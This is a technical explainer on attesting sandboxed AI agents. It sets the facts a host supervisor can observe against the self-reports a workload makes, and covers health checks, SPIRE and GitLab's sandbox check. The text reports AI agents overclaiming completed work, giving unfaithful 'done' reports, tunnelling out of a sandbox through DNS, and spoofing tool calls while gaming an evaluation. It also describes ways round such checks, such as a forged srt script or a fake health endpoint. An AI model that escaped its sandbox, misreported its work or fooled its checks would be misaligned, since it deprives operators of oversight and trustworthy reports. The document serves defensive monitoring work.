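# Runtime attestation of sandboxed AI workloads: what a supervisor observes and what the workload reports

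## Sandboxes, supervisors and the two sources of evidence

Runtime attestation means collecting evidence about a running program and comparing it with expected values, so that someone can decide how far to trust the program. Operators of AI systems need to make this decision about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell or a file editor. An agent needs files, a network and often credentials (keys or tokens that other services accept as proof of authority), and it can do damage with any of them. Many operators therefore run the agent in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that confines it. A supervisor, which is trusted software outside the sandbox, starts the agent, observes it and can stop it. The workload is the program being judged, usually an agent or a model server together with its tools.

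A supervisor has two sources of evidence about a workload. It can obtain facts from the operating system kernel, the container runtime or the hypervisor without querying the workload, and these facts make up the supervisor-observed state. It can also read the workload's output, such as a health reply, a log line or an agent's summary of its work. Any statement whose content the workload can choose is a self-report, wherever it is stored. For example, a supervisor that copies a log file containing "all tests passed" out of the sandbox has observed that the file contains those words, but it has only a self-report that the tests passed.

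Suppose a coding agent runs in a container on a company's build server, and its operator has told it to fix a failing test. The agent has committed a change to its local copy of the repository and now asks its supervisor for a credential to push the change to the hosting service. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar service that the company runs for its coding agent, Claude Code. The git client inside the sandbox holds only a narrow, purpose-built credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the push goes only to the configured branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

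### What the host can see of a container

A container is a group of ordinary processes that run on the host's kernel, without booting a second operating system. The kernel gives them a restricted view of the machine. A container runtime such as Docker unpacks an image (a packaged file system with start-up settings) and starts a process from it under restrictions. Most of those restrictions come from two kernel features, namespaces and control groups (cgroups). Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of a resource, such as process numbers, mounted file systems or network interfaces. Cgroups measure and limit the processor time and memory that a group of processes uses.

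Namespaces hide the host from a container, but the host can still see the container's processes. According to the Linux manual's *pid_namespaces(7)*, process IDs (PIDs) in a new PID namespace start at 1, as on a standalone machine, and a process can see and signal only processes in its own namespace and the namespaces below it. The host's root namespace is above all the others, so every process in every container is visible from there. A process has a different PID at each level, so the coding agent may be process 1 inside its container and process 48213 on the host. A PID that the agent writes in a message is therefore of little use to the supervisor, even if the agent is truthful. If a process instead passes its PID as a credential over a Unix domain socket, a local channel between processes, the kernel translates the number into the receiver's namespace.

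The same tree of namespaces lets the supervisor stop the workload. A process can move its future children down into a child namespace but never up into an ancestor. Process 1 of the container cannot ignore a kill signal from an ancestor namespace, and when it ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. A supervisor in a neighbouring container lacks this power unless the operator gives it access to the host's PID namespace.

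A container has no kernel of its own, so its processes send a request, called a system call, to the host's kernel whenever they open a file, start a program or make a connection. The host can record each call. The shared kernel is also the main weakness of containers. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, and *AI Sandboxes* (2026) adds that containers also depend on how the host is configured and where the image came from.

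### What the host can see of a virtual machine

A virtual machine boots its own guest kernel on virtual hardware provided by a hypervisor and a virtual machine monitor on the host. A coding agent inside the virtual machine makes its system calls to the guest kernel, so the host gets no record of them. The host can observe mainly the guest's memory, as pages of bytes, the traffic of its virtual devices, and its exits, which are the moments when the processor leaves the guest and returns control to the hypervisor.

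*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes device traffic under virtio, the usual protocol. To send a network frame, a driver in the guest writes the frame into a buffer in shared memory, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and signals the device's back end, which typically runs on the host. The back end processes the buffer, writes any response and signals back. The host can see that a frame left the guest, but not which of the guest's processes sent it. A privileged monitor can also read the guest's memory, a technique called virtual-machine introspection. It has to rebuild the list of processes from raw bytes, using knowledge of how the guest kernel lays out its data, and an attacker who controls that kernel can rearrange the data.

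A virtual machine shows the operator less of what the workload does but isolates it more strongly. *SideKernel* (2026) argues that an agent must break out through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. Several services that run other people's code, including AWS Lambda and the agent platform E2B, rely on Firecracker, a monitor with very few emulated devices. Ghosh openly accepts this trade-off in a system that runs each coding job in a Firecracker machine without a network card. The only channels out are three numbered ports that the host serves. The host records every command it starts in the machine and every outbound connection, but it records the processes that a command starts only when they try to use one of the ports. The system also treats its own helper program, which relays commands inside the guest, as untrusted.

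### The supervisor and its trusted computing base

According to Abdollahi and colleagues, the supervisor in existing agent systems enforces the rules on files and network, mediates the use of credentials and logs security-relevant operations. These controls are only as strong as the isolation between supervisor and agent, since an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the rules or alter the log. A component called a supervisor is not necessarily isolated in this way. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the documentation of a runtime for agents, places a component called the supervisor inside every sandbox workload, whereas Abdollahi and colleagues describe an OpenShell deployment with sandbox and supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers. Attestation needs a supervisor outside the sandbox, because one inside belongs to the domain being judged and may be compromised along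 with the rest of it.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. If the claim is that the coding agent's container was started from a particular image, the trusted computing base contains the processor and firmware, the host kernel, the container runtime and the supervisor. It does not contain the agent, its tools or the libraries in the image, and a flaw in any of these cannot make the claim false unless it gives access to the host. A flaw in the host kernel can make the claim false with no visible sign.

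The coding-agent example assumes that the host kernel and the container runtime answer the supervisor's queries correctly and enforce the limits it sets. This assumption can fail. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape both containers and virtual machines, and an agent that controls the host kernel can forge everything the supervisor reads from it. Their own design avoids the assumption by using trusted execution environments, which are processor features that shield a workload's memory from the host and sign statements about what was loaded. Without such hardware evidence, the operator has to trust the host.

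### The roles in remote attestation

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, separate trust, a choice that one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform the choice. They then divide the work among roles, of which five matter here:

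- The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state.
- The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow.
- The reference value provider supplies the expected values with which the verifier compares the evidence.
- The endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly.

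An attester has two parts: a target environment, which is measured, and an attesting environment, which does the measuring. The evidence an attester produces about its own state is therefore not a self-report. Birkholz and colleagues require that the target be unable to give the attesting environment false information about its trustworthiness, and they note that "Normally, Claims are not self-asserted". When a computer boots, for example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel.

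The coding agent's request for a push credential starts the same kind of process. The company's build system, acting as the reference value provider, has already produced an approved image for coding agents and published its image digest, the SHA-256 hash that identifies the image's exact contents. When the request arrives, the supervisor identifies the container it came from and queries the container runtime for the image that container was started from. The result, a container identifier paired with a digest, is a claim, and together with the time of the reading it forms the evidence. The supervisor compares the digest with the approved one. If they match, it records a positive result, and its credential-issuing component applies its own policy, for instance that an agent from this image may push to one branch of one repository.

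The container is the target environment. The supervisor and the kernel and runtime beneath it form the attesting environment, so the attester is the whole host, not the agent. The supervisor is also the verifier and, since it grants the credential, the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles, and a verifier and relying party on the same machine need no protocol between them. The endorser role is nearly unfilled, because no manufacturer vouches for the measuring software and the operator who installed the host simply accepts it. The agent's request starts the procedure but adds no claim to the evidence.

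Combining the roles removes signatures and network messages, so there are no messages to forge or replay. It also means that nobody else checks the supervisor's work. If a separate company holds the credential, its service needs remote attestation, for which the RFC gives two patterns. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts.

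### Freshness

Genuine evidence can be out of date. Freshness is the assurance that evidence describes the present state and is not a replay of an earlier one. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to get it. The attester can sign a timestamp, if both sides have trustworthy clocks. The verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, which the attester must include in the signed evidence. Or a third party can distribute identifiers for successive periods, and the verifier accepts only evidence containing a recent identifier.

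A nonce proves less than it seems to. It shows that the attester signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce, but the value inside may be much older. Let NS be the time at which the verifier sends the nonce and RG the time at which it produces its result, both on the verifier's clock. Let VG be the time at which the attester generated the value and EG the time at which it generated the evidence, both on the attester's clock. The attester cannot have signed before the nonce was sent, so the age of the value at appraisal is at most

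(RG − NS) + (EG − VG),

and the verifier accepts the value if this sum is below its threshold. No synchronised clocks are necessary, because each bracket uses only one clock. If the exchange took 2 seconds but the attester had read the value 40 seconds before signing, the value may be 42 seconds old, and a verifier with a threshold of 5 seconds should refuse it. The second bracket comes from the attester, so the check works only if the verifier trusts the attester to state that interval correctly.

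A supervisor that does its own measuring has a single clock and no network over which old evidence could be replayed, but its cached results can still be out of date. If it reuses a container lookup from an hour ago, that container may have stopped and another may have taken its place. Even a new lookup leaves a gap, since the state can change between the reading and the grant. Birkholz and colleagues treat this race as unavoidable and aim only to keep the gap short enough for the decision at hand.

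### Three questions about one workload

Before it grants the credential, the supervisor may check which software was started, whether the requester is the same running instance as before, and how that instance is behaving now. These checks rely on different measurements, and a workload can pass one but fail another.

The image digest is evidence about the software, but it cannot identify an instance, because any number of containers can run from the same image. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws this distinction for agents in general, giving separate identities to a model, an agent's configuration and a running workload, and noting that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. If the supervisor approved the coding agent at 10:00 and the container crashed and restarted at 10:05, the digest still matches, but the approval belonged to a process that no longer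 exists.

Neither kind of identity establishes how a workload will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content". The same coding agent, in the same process, may follow instructions that an outsider has written into a README file. It may also misbehave without any outsider's involvement. Ghosh recounts a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses, because the network filter did not cover that path. A digest taken at the start would not have revealed the tunnelling.

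In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) make a similar division into layers. Their platform layer covers whether the workload runs inside a genuine trusted execution environment with known-good firmware. The coding-agent example uses no such hardware and relies on an honest host instead. Their image layer covers what was loaded, and their runtime layer covers how it behaves. They recommend new runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default, because a workload can pass a check at boot and load unauthorised code afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further on behaviour with AEGIS, a design for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from the job it was authorised to do.

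### What the supervisor can look up and what the agent can only claim

A proxy can record evidence of a push that passes through it. An NVIDIA tutorial for OpenShell shows the log entry from a coding agent's attempt to write a file to GitHub. The entry lists the method (PUT), the file path, the destination host and port, the decision to deny the request, and the rule behind that decision. The proxy took these details from the request and the policy. The tutorial then has the user ask the agent to check the sandbox logs, and the agent's answer is a self-report, unlike the log entry.

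A proxy can also keep the credential outside the boundary that contains the agent and add it to approved requests. In its guidance on secure deployment, Anthropic recommends this pattern for high-security uses. The supervisor then decides on each push separately, instead of deciding once whether to give the agent a key.

| Subject | The supervisor can look up | The agent can only claim |
|---|---|---|
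| Software | Image digest, start-up settings and mounted directories | That nothing it has read or downloaded since has changed its aims |
| Instance | Container identifier, PID on the host and process start time | That it remembers the task and is carrying on with it |
| Behaviour | System calls, if the host records them, and connections through the proxy | Why it ran a command, or that it ignored instructions hidden in a file |
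| The push | Repository, branch and changed files, if the proxy can read the request | That the change is correct and does only what the task required |

Some entries can move from the right-hand column to the middle one if the supervisor does more work. The agent's statement that the tests pass is a self-report, but the supervisor can run the tests on the proposed change itself, in a clean container that the agent cannot reach. It can also compare the repository in the request with the one in the job the operator assigned. The agent's reason for making the change is harder to move, because neither the kernel nor the container runtime records it.

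## Why a workload's own health report cannot earn it trust

The coding agent can report on anything the supervisor's lookups don't cover. Suppose the agent's container answers a health check with "healthy" just before the agent requests its push credential. Whether this answer should count in the agent's favour depends on how often a workload that should not have the credential would give the same answer.

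### The value of a report as a likelihood ratio

Call a workload sound if it runs the approved software and does what its operator intended. Let S be the event that a workload is sound, B the event that it is not, and H the event that it reports itself healthy. Bayes' theorem, written with odds, gives

P(S | H) / P(B | H) = [P(S) / P(B)] × [P(H | S) / P(H | B)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often sound workloads report healthy with how often unsound ones do. The report can change the supervisor's estimate only through this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the estimate does not change.

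Suppose the supervisor assigns each workload a 95% prior probability of being sound, or odds of 19 to 1. Sound workloads report healthy 99% of the time, and timeouts and false alarms account for the rest. If the unsound workloads all have ordinary faults, such as a full disk or a deadlocked thread, they might still report healthy 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, so a healthy report raises the odds to about 376 to 1 and the probability of soundness to about 99.7%. If instead an attacker controls the unsound workloads and makes them imitate sound ones, including the occasional timeout, the ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1 and the probability remains 95%.

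Most operators face both dangers. The table below assumes that 4% of workloads are faulty and 1% are compromised, with the same reporting rates as before.

| State of the workload | Before any report | After "healthy" | After "unhealthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 98.75% | 20.0% |
| Faulty | 4% | 0.21% | 79.8% |
| Compromised | 1% | 1.04% | 0.21% |

A healthy report almost rules out a fault, which raises the probability that the workload is sound. But it leaves the odds of sound against compromised at 95 to 1. Even a health check that caught every fault could not raise the probability of soundness above 95/96, or just under 99%. Going higher would require evidence that a compromised workload cannot imitate. An operator deciding whether to send a web server more traffic can use the report, because the main worry there is faults. The main worry in handing over a credential is compromise,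 the last row of the table.

An operator can estimate from past failures how often faulty workloads report healthy. An attacker chooses that rate for a compromised workload and can change it after the operator has measured it, so the supervisor should assume a ratio no better than 1. Asking again does not help, because multiplying a hundred ratios of 1 still gives 1. Repeated replies are weak evidence even about faults. An endpoint that returns "OK" without checking anything will return it every time, so a supervisor that treated each reply as independent would soon calculate that the workload was almost certainly healthy, even though nothing had been checked.

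### Health probes, heartbeats and guest agents

Operators already collect many health reports, mostly to find faults. The simplest mechanism is an HTTP health endpoint, a web address within the workload that returns a status code on request. Some endpoints show only that the web server is running, while others first test a database connection or run a short query through a model. In both cases the workload itself produces the answer. With a heartbeat, the workload sends messages at fixed intervals without being asked, and a monitor raises an alarm when they stop. This detects a crashed process, which cannot send anything, but it can miss a compromised process, which can keep sending messages.

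Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has these checks built in. On each machine, a program called the kubelet probes the containers. It can send an HTTP request and accept any status from 200 to 399, open a TCP connection, make a remote procedure call, or run a command inside the container. By default it probes every ten seconds and acts after three failures in a row. If a liveness probe fails, the kubelet restarts the container. If a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending traffic to the container's pod, which is the group of containers it runs in.

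The kubelet runs outside the container and can observe that a port accepted a connection or that a server returned status 200. Concluding that the server is fit to handle users' prompts requires assuming that its response is truthful. This matters for readiness probes because when one succeeds, Kubernetes begins to route requests to the pod, including any private data they contain. That is reasonable only if another check has already established what the pod is running.

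Docker's HEALTHCHECK is easier to misread. The image contains a test command, often a request to a web page served by the container itself. The Docker daemon, which manages containers from the host, runs this command inside the container every 30 seconds by default. The daemon marks the container healthy if the command exits with code 0, and unhealthy after three consecutive failures. It stores the result in the container's metadata, where a supervisor finds it in the same record as the image identifier and the start time.

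Those neighbouring fields record what the runtime itself did when it chose the image and started the process, but the health status depends on programs and files that the sandbox supplied. A workload that can write to its own file system might replace the test program with a script that exits with 0, or leave the test alone and serve the page the test expects. The daemon observes only that a command exited with 0. The rest of the health status is a self-report, even though the workload cannot edit the metadata that stores it. An operator can override the command when starting the container, but the new command still uses the container's files and queries its processes.

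The host can observe less inside a virtual machine, so operators often install a guest agent, a small program in the guest that answers the host's queries over a virtual device. The QEMU guest agent, for instance, can report the guest's operating system version, network addresses and logged-in users. Anyone who controls the guest kernel controls these answers. The host can check a few of them, for example by comparing a reported network address with the traffic on the virtual network card, but it has no independent source for the list of users.

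A supervisor can also check a report against its own observations. If a model server reports that it is busy answering requests while the host has measured almost no processor time for ten minutes, something is wrong. The mismatch is useful even before anyone knows the cause.

### The lying endpoint problem

Network engineers faced this problem two decades ago with network access control (NAC), in which a company checked each laptop before admitting it to the internal network. Client software on the laptop reported its patch level, antivirus status and similar facts to a server, which compared them with the company's policy. In 2007, Hanna's *Preventing NAC Attacks* described what he called the "lying endpoint problem". Malware on an infected laptop may make it report good health, and the server then admits it. Hanna was mainly concerned with rootkits, a kind of malware that alters the operating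 system so that other programs cannot see the malware's files. The reporting client may then be intact but still give a false answer, because the operating system gives it false data.

The IETF took up NAC the following year in *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008), which sets out requirements for standard protocols but places the detection of lying endpoints out of scope. Its model needs an endpoint that accurately reports its own posture, meaning its configuration and status. The document acknowledges that malware could influence the client and that a dangerous machine could then pass the assessment and enter the network.

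The omission made sense because Sangster and colleagues had in mind mostly company-owned laptops whose users had agreed to the company's rules. They excluded places such as coffee shops, where no such agreement exists. Missing updates do not make a laptop misreport its state, so its report has a likelihood ratio well above 1. SC Media's trade article *Solving the lying endpoint problem* adds that most malware of the time could not tamper with integrity reporting, and that false reports came mainly from rootkits. But nothing in the protocol prevented other malware from gaining that ability.

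Hanna discusses three remedies. An administrator can start the laptop from a clean disc and scan it while the rootkit is not running, but doing this regularly for every machine costs too much, and a rootkit in the firmware loads before the clean system does. The company can monitor each laptop after it connects, but by then the laptop is inside the network, and a program that records keystrokes may produce no suspicious traffic. Hanna prefers the third, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This chip stores a hash of each piece of boot software before it runs, so that a server can later compare the hashes with a list of acceptable ones.

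He considered the problem solved for machines with this hardware, but the SC Media article describes remaining difficulties. An attacker with physical access can tamper with the connection between the chip and the motherboard, and someone has to maintain the list of known good configurations. Operating systems also load so many drivers and libraries that hashing and verifying them all is difficult.

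All three remedies put the observer somewhere the malware does not control. A NAC server across the network had no such position, since it had only the laptop's traffic and the laptop's own report. A container's supervisor is better placed because the host kernel sits beneath the workload. But its task is harder in another respect. Malware on a laptop had to subvert the operating system to produce a false report, whereas an AI agent writes its reports in ordinary language, and a paragraph of hostile text in a file it reads may be enough to change them.

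### GitLab's sandbox check

A current service for AI agents, run by the code-hosting company GitLab, has a check with a similar weakness. It runs agents in jobs called flows, on a machine called a runner. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a program named `srt`, the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, wraps the flow from within the job and limits which domains it can reach and which directories it can write to. The job first searches for the `srt` command and prints "SRT found, creating config...". It then tests whether `srt` can create a sandbox. If either step fails, the flow by default runs without a sandbox and leaves a warning in the job log. The owner of a top-level group can require the sandbox, in which case the job stops with an error instead.

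GitLab supplies `srt` in its default image, but a project that uses a custom image or a `setup_script` (a list of commands that run before the flow) can decide which program the name `srt` refers to. Someone could install a short script under that name that ignores the sandbox settings and runs whatever command it receives. The search would find this script, a test that only ran a command through it would succeed, and the job log would look like that of a confined flow. GitLab therefore warns that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such projects.

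Several people may be able to make the substitution. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* explains that the commands in `setup_script` run outside the sandbox and can access the OAuth token of the user who triggered the flow. GitLab's *security considerations* point out that anyone with write access to the configuration file influences what runs for every user who later triggers a flow in the project. A coding agent could have the same influence if a reviewer merged its change to the file without noticing what the change did.

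The warning in the log deserves more attention than the success message because it is probably true. Someone who forged `srt` would have no reason to make it report that the flow is running without a sandbox. For network isolation that does not depend on the image, GitLab's *Configure images for flow execution* suggests controls on the runner, such as firewall rules. A firewall on the runner's host drops a forbidden connection regardless of which `srt` the job used.

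### Measuring agents' accounts of their own work

The arithmetic above assumed a workload's reporting rates, but researchers have measured some of them for AI agents by comparing agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks were feasible, the files fitted in every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

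The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not disclose the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

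Of the 774 incomplete runs, 622 (80.4%) ended in a report that mentioned no gap. If all 366 complete runs did too, the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum of 1/0.804, or about 1.24. A user who knew these figures would put the chance of a complete reading at 32.1% before seeing the report, and at most 37.0% (366/988) after seeing one that admitted no gap. An explicit claim to have read everything raises the chance to at most 47.2%. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

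The false claims also concealed failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues caution against generalising these rates, because they designed the tasks to demand thorough reading and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They also make no assumption about intent, which hardly matters to the supervisor here because the ratio is close to 1 whatever the cause.

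In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and checked each report against the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This does not conflict with Smyth and colleagues' 80.4%, which is a share of incomplete runs rather than of all reports.

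Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which an agent admitted an error after a user challenged its claim. In one, an agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to the number of files checked, 236. That number showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older commit, whose process was still running. A third agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's fork that the pull request tracked. A supervisor with a proxy on the git traffic would have logged the actual destination.

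Reports also leave out most of what an agent does. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. The share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader cannot use it as a warning sign.

Using a second model to check the first one's report has had mixed results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count false claims this way, then checked 99 claims by hand. The model accepted 66 of them as supported, while a human reader of the same logs accepted 36, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra, which compares each claim with the tool records using a list of common kinds of error. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and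 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 59.7% when given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims.

Any checker of this kind depends on its records. In most agent software, the program around the model writes the log of tool calls. If the agent can alter that log, it becomes a self-report too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. According to the investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

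### Which model is behind the API

An agent often reaches its language model through another company's API, and the model name in the reply is the provider's self-report. The supervisor can see which server the agent contacts but not which model produced the text, and a provider can save money by billing for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name only produces another self-report. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tests this method, called identity prompting, alongside statistical ones. It also considers providers that try to evade the audit, for example by randomly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

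Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and closely examined three, testing eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families on each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of queries and compares the style of the answers with the fingerprints of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and another 3 matched the right model but at an unusually large distance from its fingerprint. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a set of medical exam questions, the three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, against 83.82% for Google's own.

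Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on endpoints whose true model they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so a mismatch is about 32 times as likely when the model has been substituted as when it has not. A provider's own statement offers no comparable evidence. They stress, though, that a fingerprint match is evidence of the model's identity, not proof, and doesn't show that the operator meant to deceive. The error rates also assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised the test queries could send them to the genuine model and all other queries to a cheaper one.

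Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses another model for only some requests, because no single reply reveals it. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated providers that answer 10% of requests with another model. The researchers calibrated two earlier statistical tests to tolerate honest differences in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. With 200 requests, the calibrated tests never detected the substitution. The company's own test, which counts replies that would be very surprising from the advertised model, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups. It never detected it in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

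### Signatures, keys and challenges

If the coding agent signs each health report with a private key, the signature shows that someone with the key produced the report and that nobody altered it in transit. This helps if a neighbouring container might send reports in the agent's name, but it does not show whether the report is true. A compromised agent is as likely to sign "healthy" as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

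If the signing key is in a file or in memory inside the sandbox, whoever takes over the workload can use it. They may also be able to copy it and sign reports from another machine after the supervisor has stopped the container. The operator could move the key into a separate signing service on the host. If that service signs whatever text the workload sends, the signature only shows that the workload sent the text. If the service signs facts it has looked up itself, the signature is useful evidence, but of supervisor-observed state, and the workload's report is no longer part of it. A key held in hardware, as in a TPM or a trusted execution environment, likewise helps because the hardware signs its own measurements.

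Challenge and response adds a nonce to the signed reply, which prevents the replay of an earlier reply. However, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and a compromised workload can sign a new false statement for every challenge.

A more demanding challenge requires the workload to compute something about itself, such as a hash of the nonce together with its own program file. An altered workload can pass by keeping a copy of the original file and hashing that instead. In the 2000s researchers proposed strict time limits on such computations, so that using the clean copy would cause a detectable delay. Those schemes require exact knowledge of the hardware and undisturbed timing, and neither is available in a container that shares its processor with others. It is simpler for a supervisor on the host to read the file and compute the hash itself.

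A workload can also pass the challenge on to another machine. Sangster and colleagues describe an infected machine with valid credentials that, when the server asks for its posture, forwards the request to a clean machine and returns that machine's answer. They recommend binding the posture cryptographically to the authenticated session, so that the server can verify which machine it came from. This prevents the infected machine from passing off another machine's answer as its own, but it can still fabricate one.

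Some challenges yield information because a workload can answer them only if it has the property being tested. A model that solves a hard mathematics problem has shown that it, or something it can consult, can solve that problem. But the property that matters for a credential is that the workload will not misuse it, and a capable workload that would misuse the credential can pass any test of capability.

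### What a report can still do

A workload's report may therefore lower the supervisor's trust in the workload, but may never raise it above the level that the supervisor's own observations justify. The supervisor acts on the lower of two trust levels, the one its observations support and the one the report suggests. It treats a missing heartbeat as an unfavourable report. The later section on trust decisions covers how the supervisor determines the level its observations support.

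The asymmetry comes from the workloads' incentives. An imitator gains nothing by reporting a fault, so most reports of faults come from workloads that have one. In the table above, an unhealthy report lowered the probability that the workload was sound from 95% to 20%. There is some evidence that AI agents follow the same pattern. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. The counts are small, and none of these agents had anything to gain by feigning failure.

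In some systems a workload can gain from reporting a fault. The report might trigger a repair mode with wider permissions, or a restart that erases traces of an intrusion. An attacker might also want an outage, which the supervisor will cause if it shuts down every workload that reports a problem. The supervisor should therefore respond to an unfavourable report only by withdrawing things, such as a credential or new traffic, and should save its logs before restarting anything.

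The supervisor can also use a report to decide what to check. If the coding agent names a commit as the fix for the failing test, the supervisor can test that commit for itself. A pass is equally good evidence whether or not the agent suggested the commit.

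## Container metadata: identifying a workload from the host

When the coding agent requests its push credential, the supervisor must first identify the container that sent the request. It cannot rely on a name in the request, because that would be a self-report. SPIRE, an open-source system, identifies the container using information from the host. It implements SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and giving them short-lived credentials.

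*Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) describes the circular problem with secrets that led to SPIFFE. A program needs a password to reach a database, but if the operator keeps that password in a secrets store, the program needs another secret to open the store. In 2016 Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes, proposed using the kernel to identify the calling program, so that it would need no credential.

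Under the SPIFFE standard, the service that issues identities must not require callers to authenticate, and its method of identifying them "MUST NOT require the workload to actively participate". A workload's certificate request has no parameters. A workload requesting a signed token can specify an identity, but under the standard the service should refuse unless the workload is entitled to it.

### From a socket connection to an identity

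SPIRE consists of a central server and, on each machine (node), a helper program called the SPIRE agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. Before the SPIRE agent can identify any workload, it has to prove to the server which node it is running on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* lists several forms of proof, including an identity document from the cloud provider, a key stored in a TPM, and a single-use token generated by the server. The server then sends the SPIRE agent the registration entries for its node. Each entry pairs an identity with selectors, which are observed attributes that a workload must have to receive that identity.

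The remaining steps take place on the node. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, traced them in a Kubernetes cluster:

1. The workload connects to a Unix domain socket provided by the SPIRE agent and requests an identity.
2. The SPIRE agent obtains the caller's PID from the kernel.
3. It reads the kernel's cgroup or mount record for that PID. On a Kubernetes node, a path in this record contains the identifiers of the pod and the container.
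4. It fetches the list of pods on the node from the kubelet and finds the pod that matches both identifiers.
5. It turns the pod's details into selectors, such as `k8s:ns:default` for the namespace and `k8s:sa:default` for the service account, the account that the pod uses within Kubernetes. Another plugin adds the process's user and group IDs.
6. It compares these selectors with its registration entries. If it observed every selector that an entry requires, it returns a certificate for that entry's identity, with a private key and the public keys needed to check other workloads' certificates.

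The workload contributes only the connection. Like the supervisor in the coding-agent example, the SPIRE agent both collects the evidence and appraises it.

Step 3 requires seeing processes in other containers. For this reason, Teleport's *Workload Attestation*, which documents a similar system, tells operators to run the attesting program in the host's PID namespace. Step 4 requires that the pod list really comes from the kubelet. Vega's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020) warned that the SPIRE agent, as then configured for Kubernetes, did not verify the kubelet's identity, and suggested turning verification on. The plugin's settings, listed on pkg.go.dev, include an option to skip this check and a limit on how many times the plugin looks for the caller's container.

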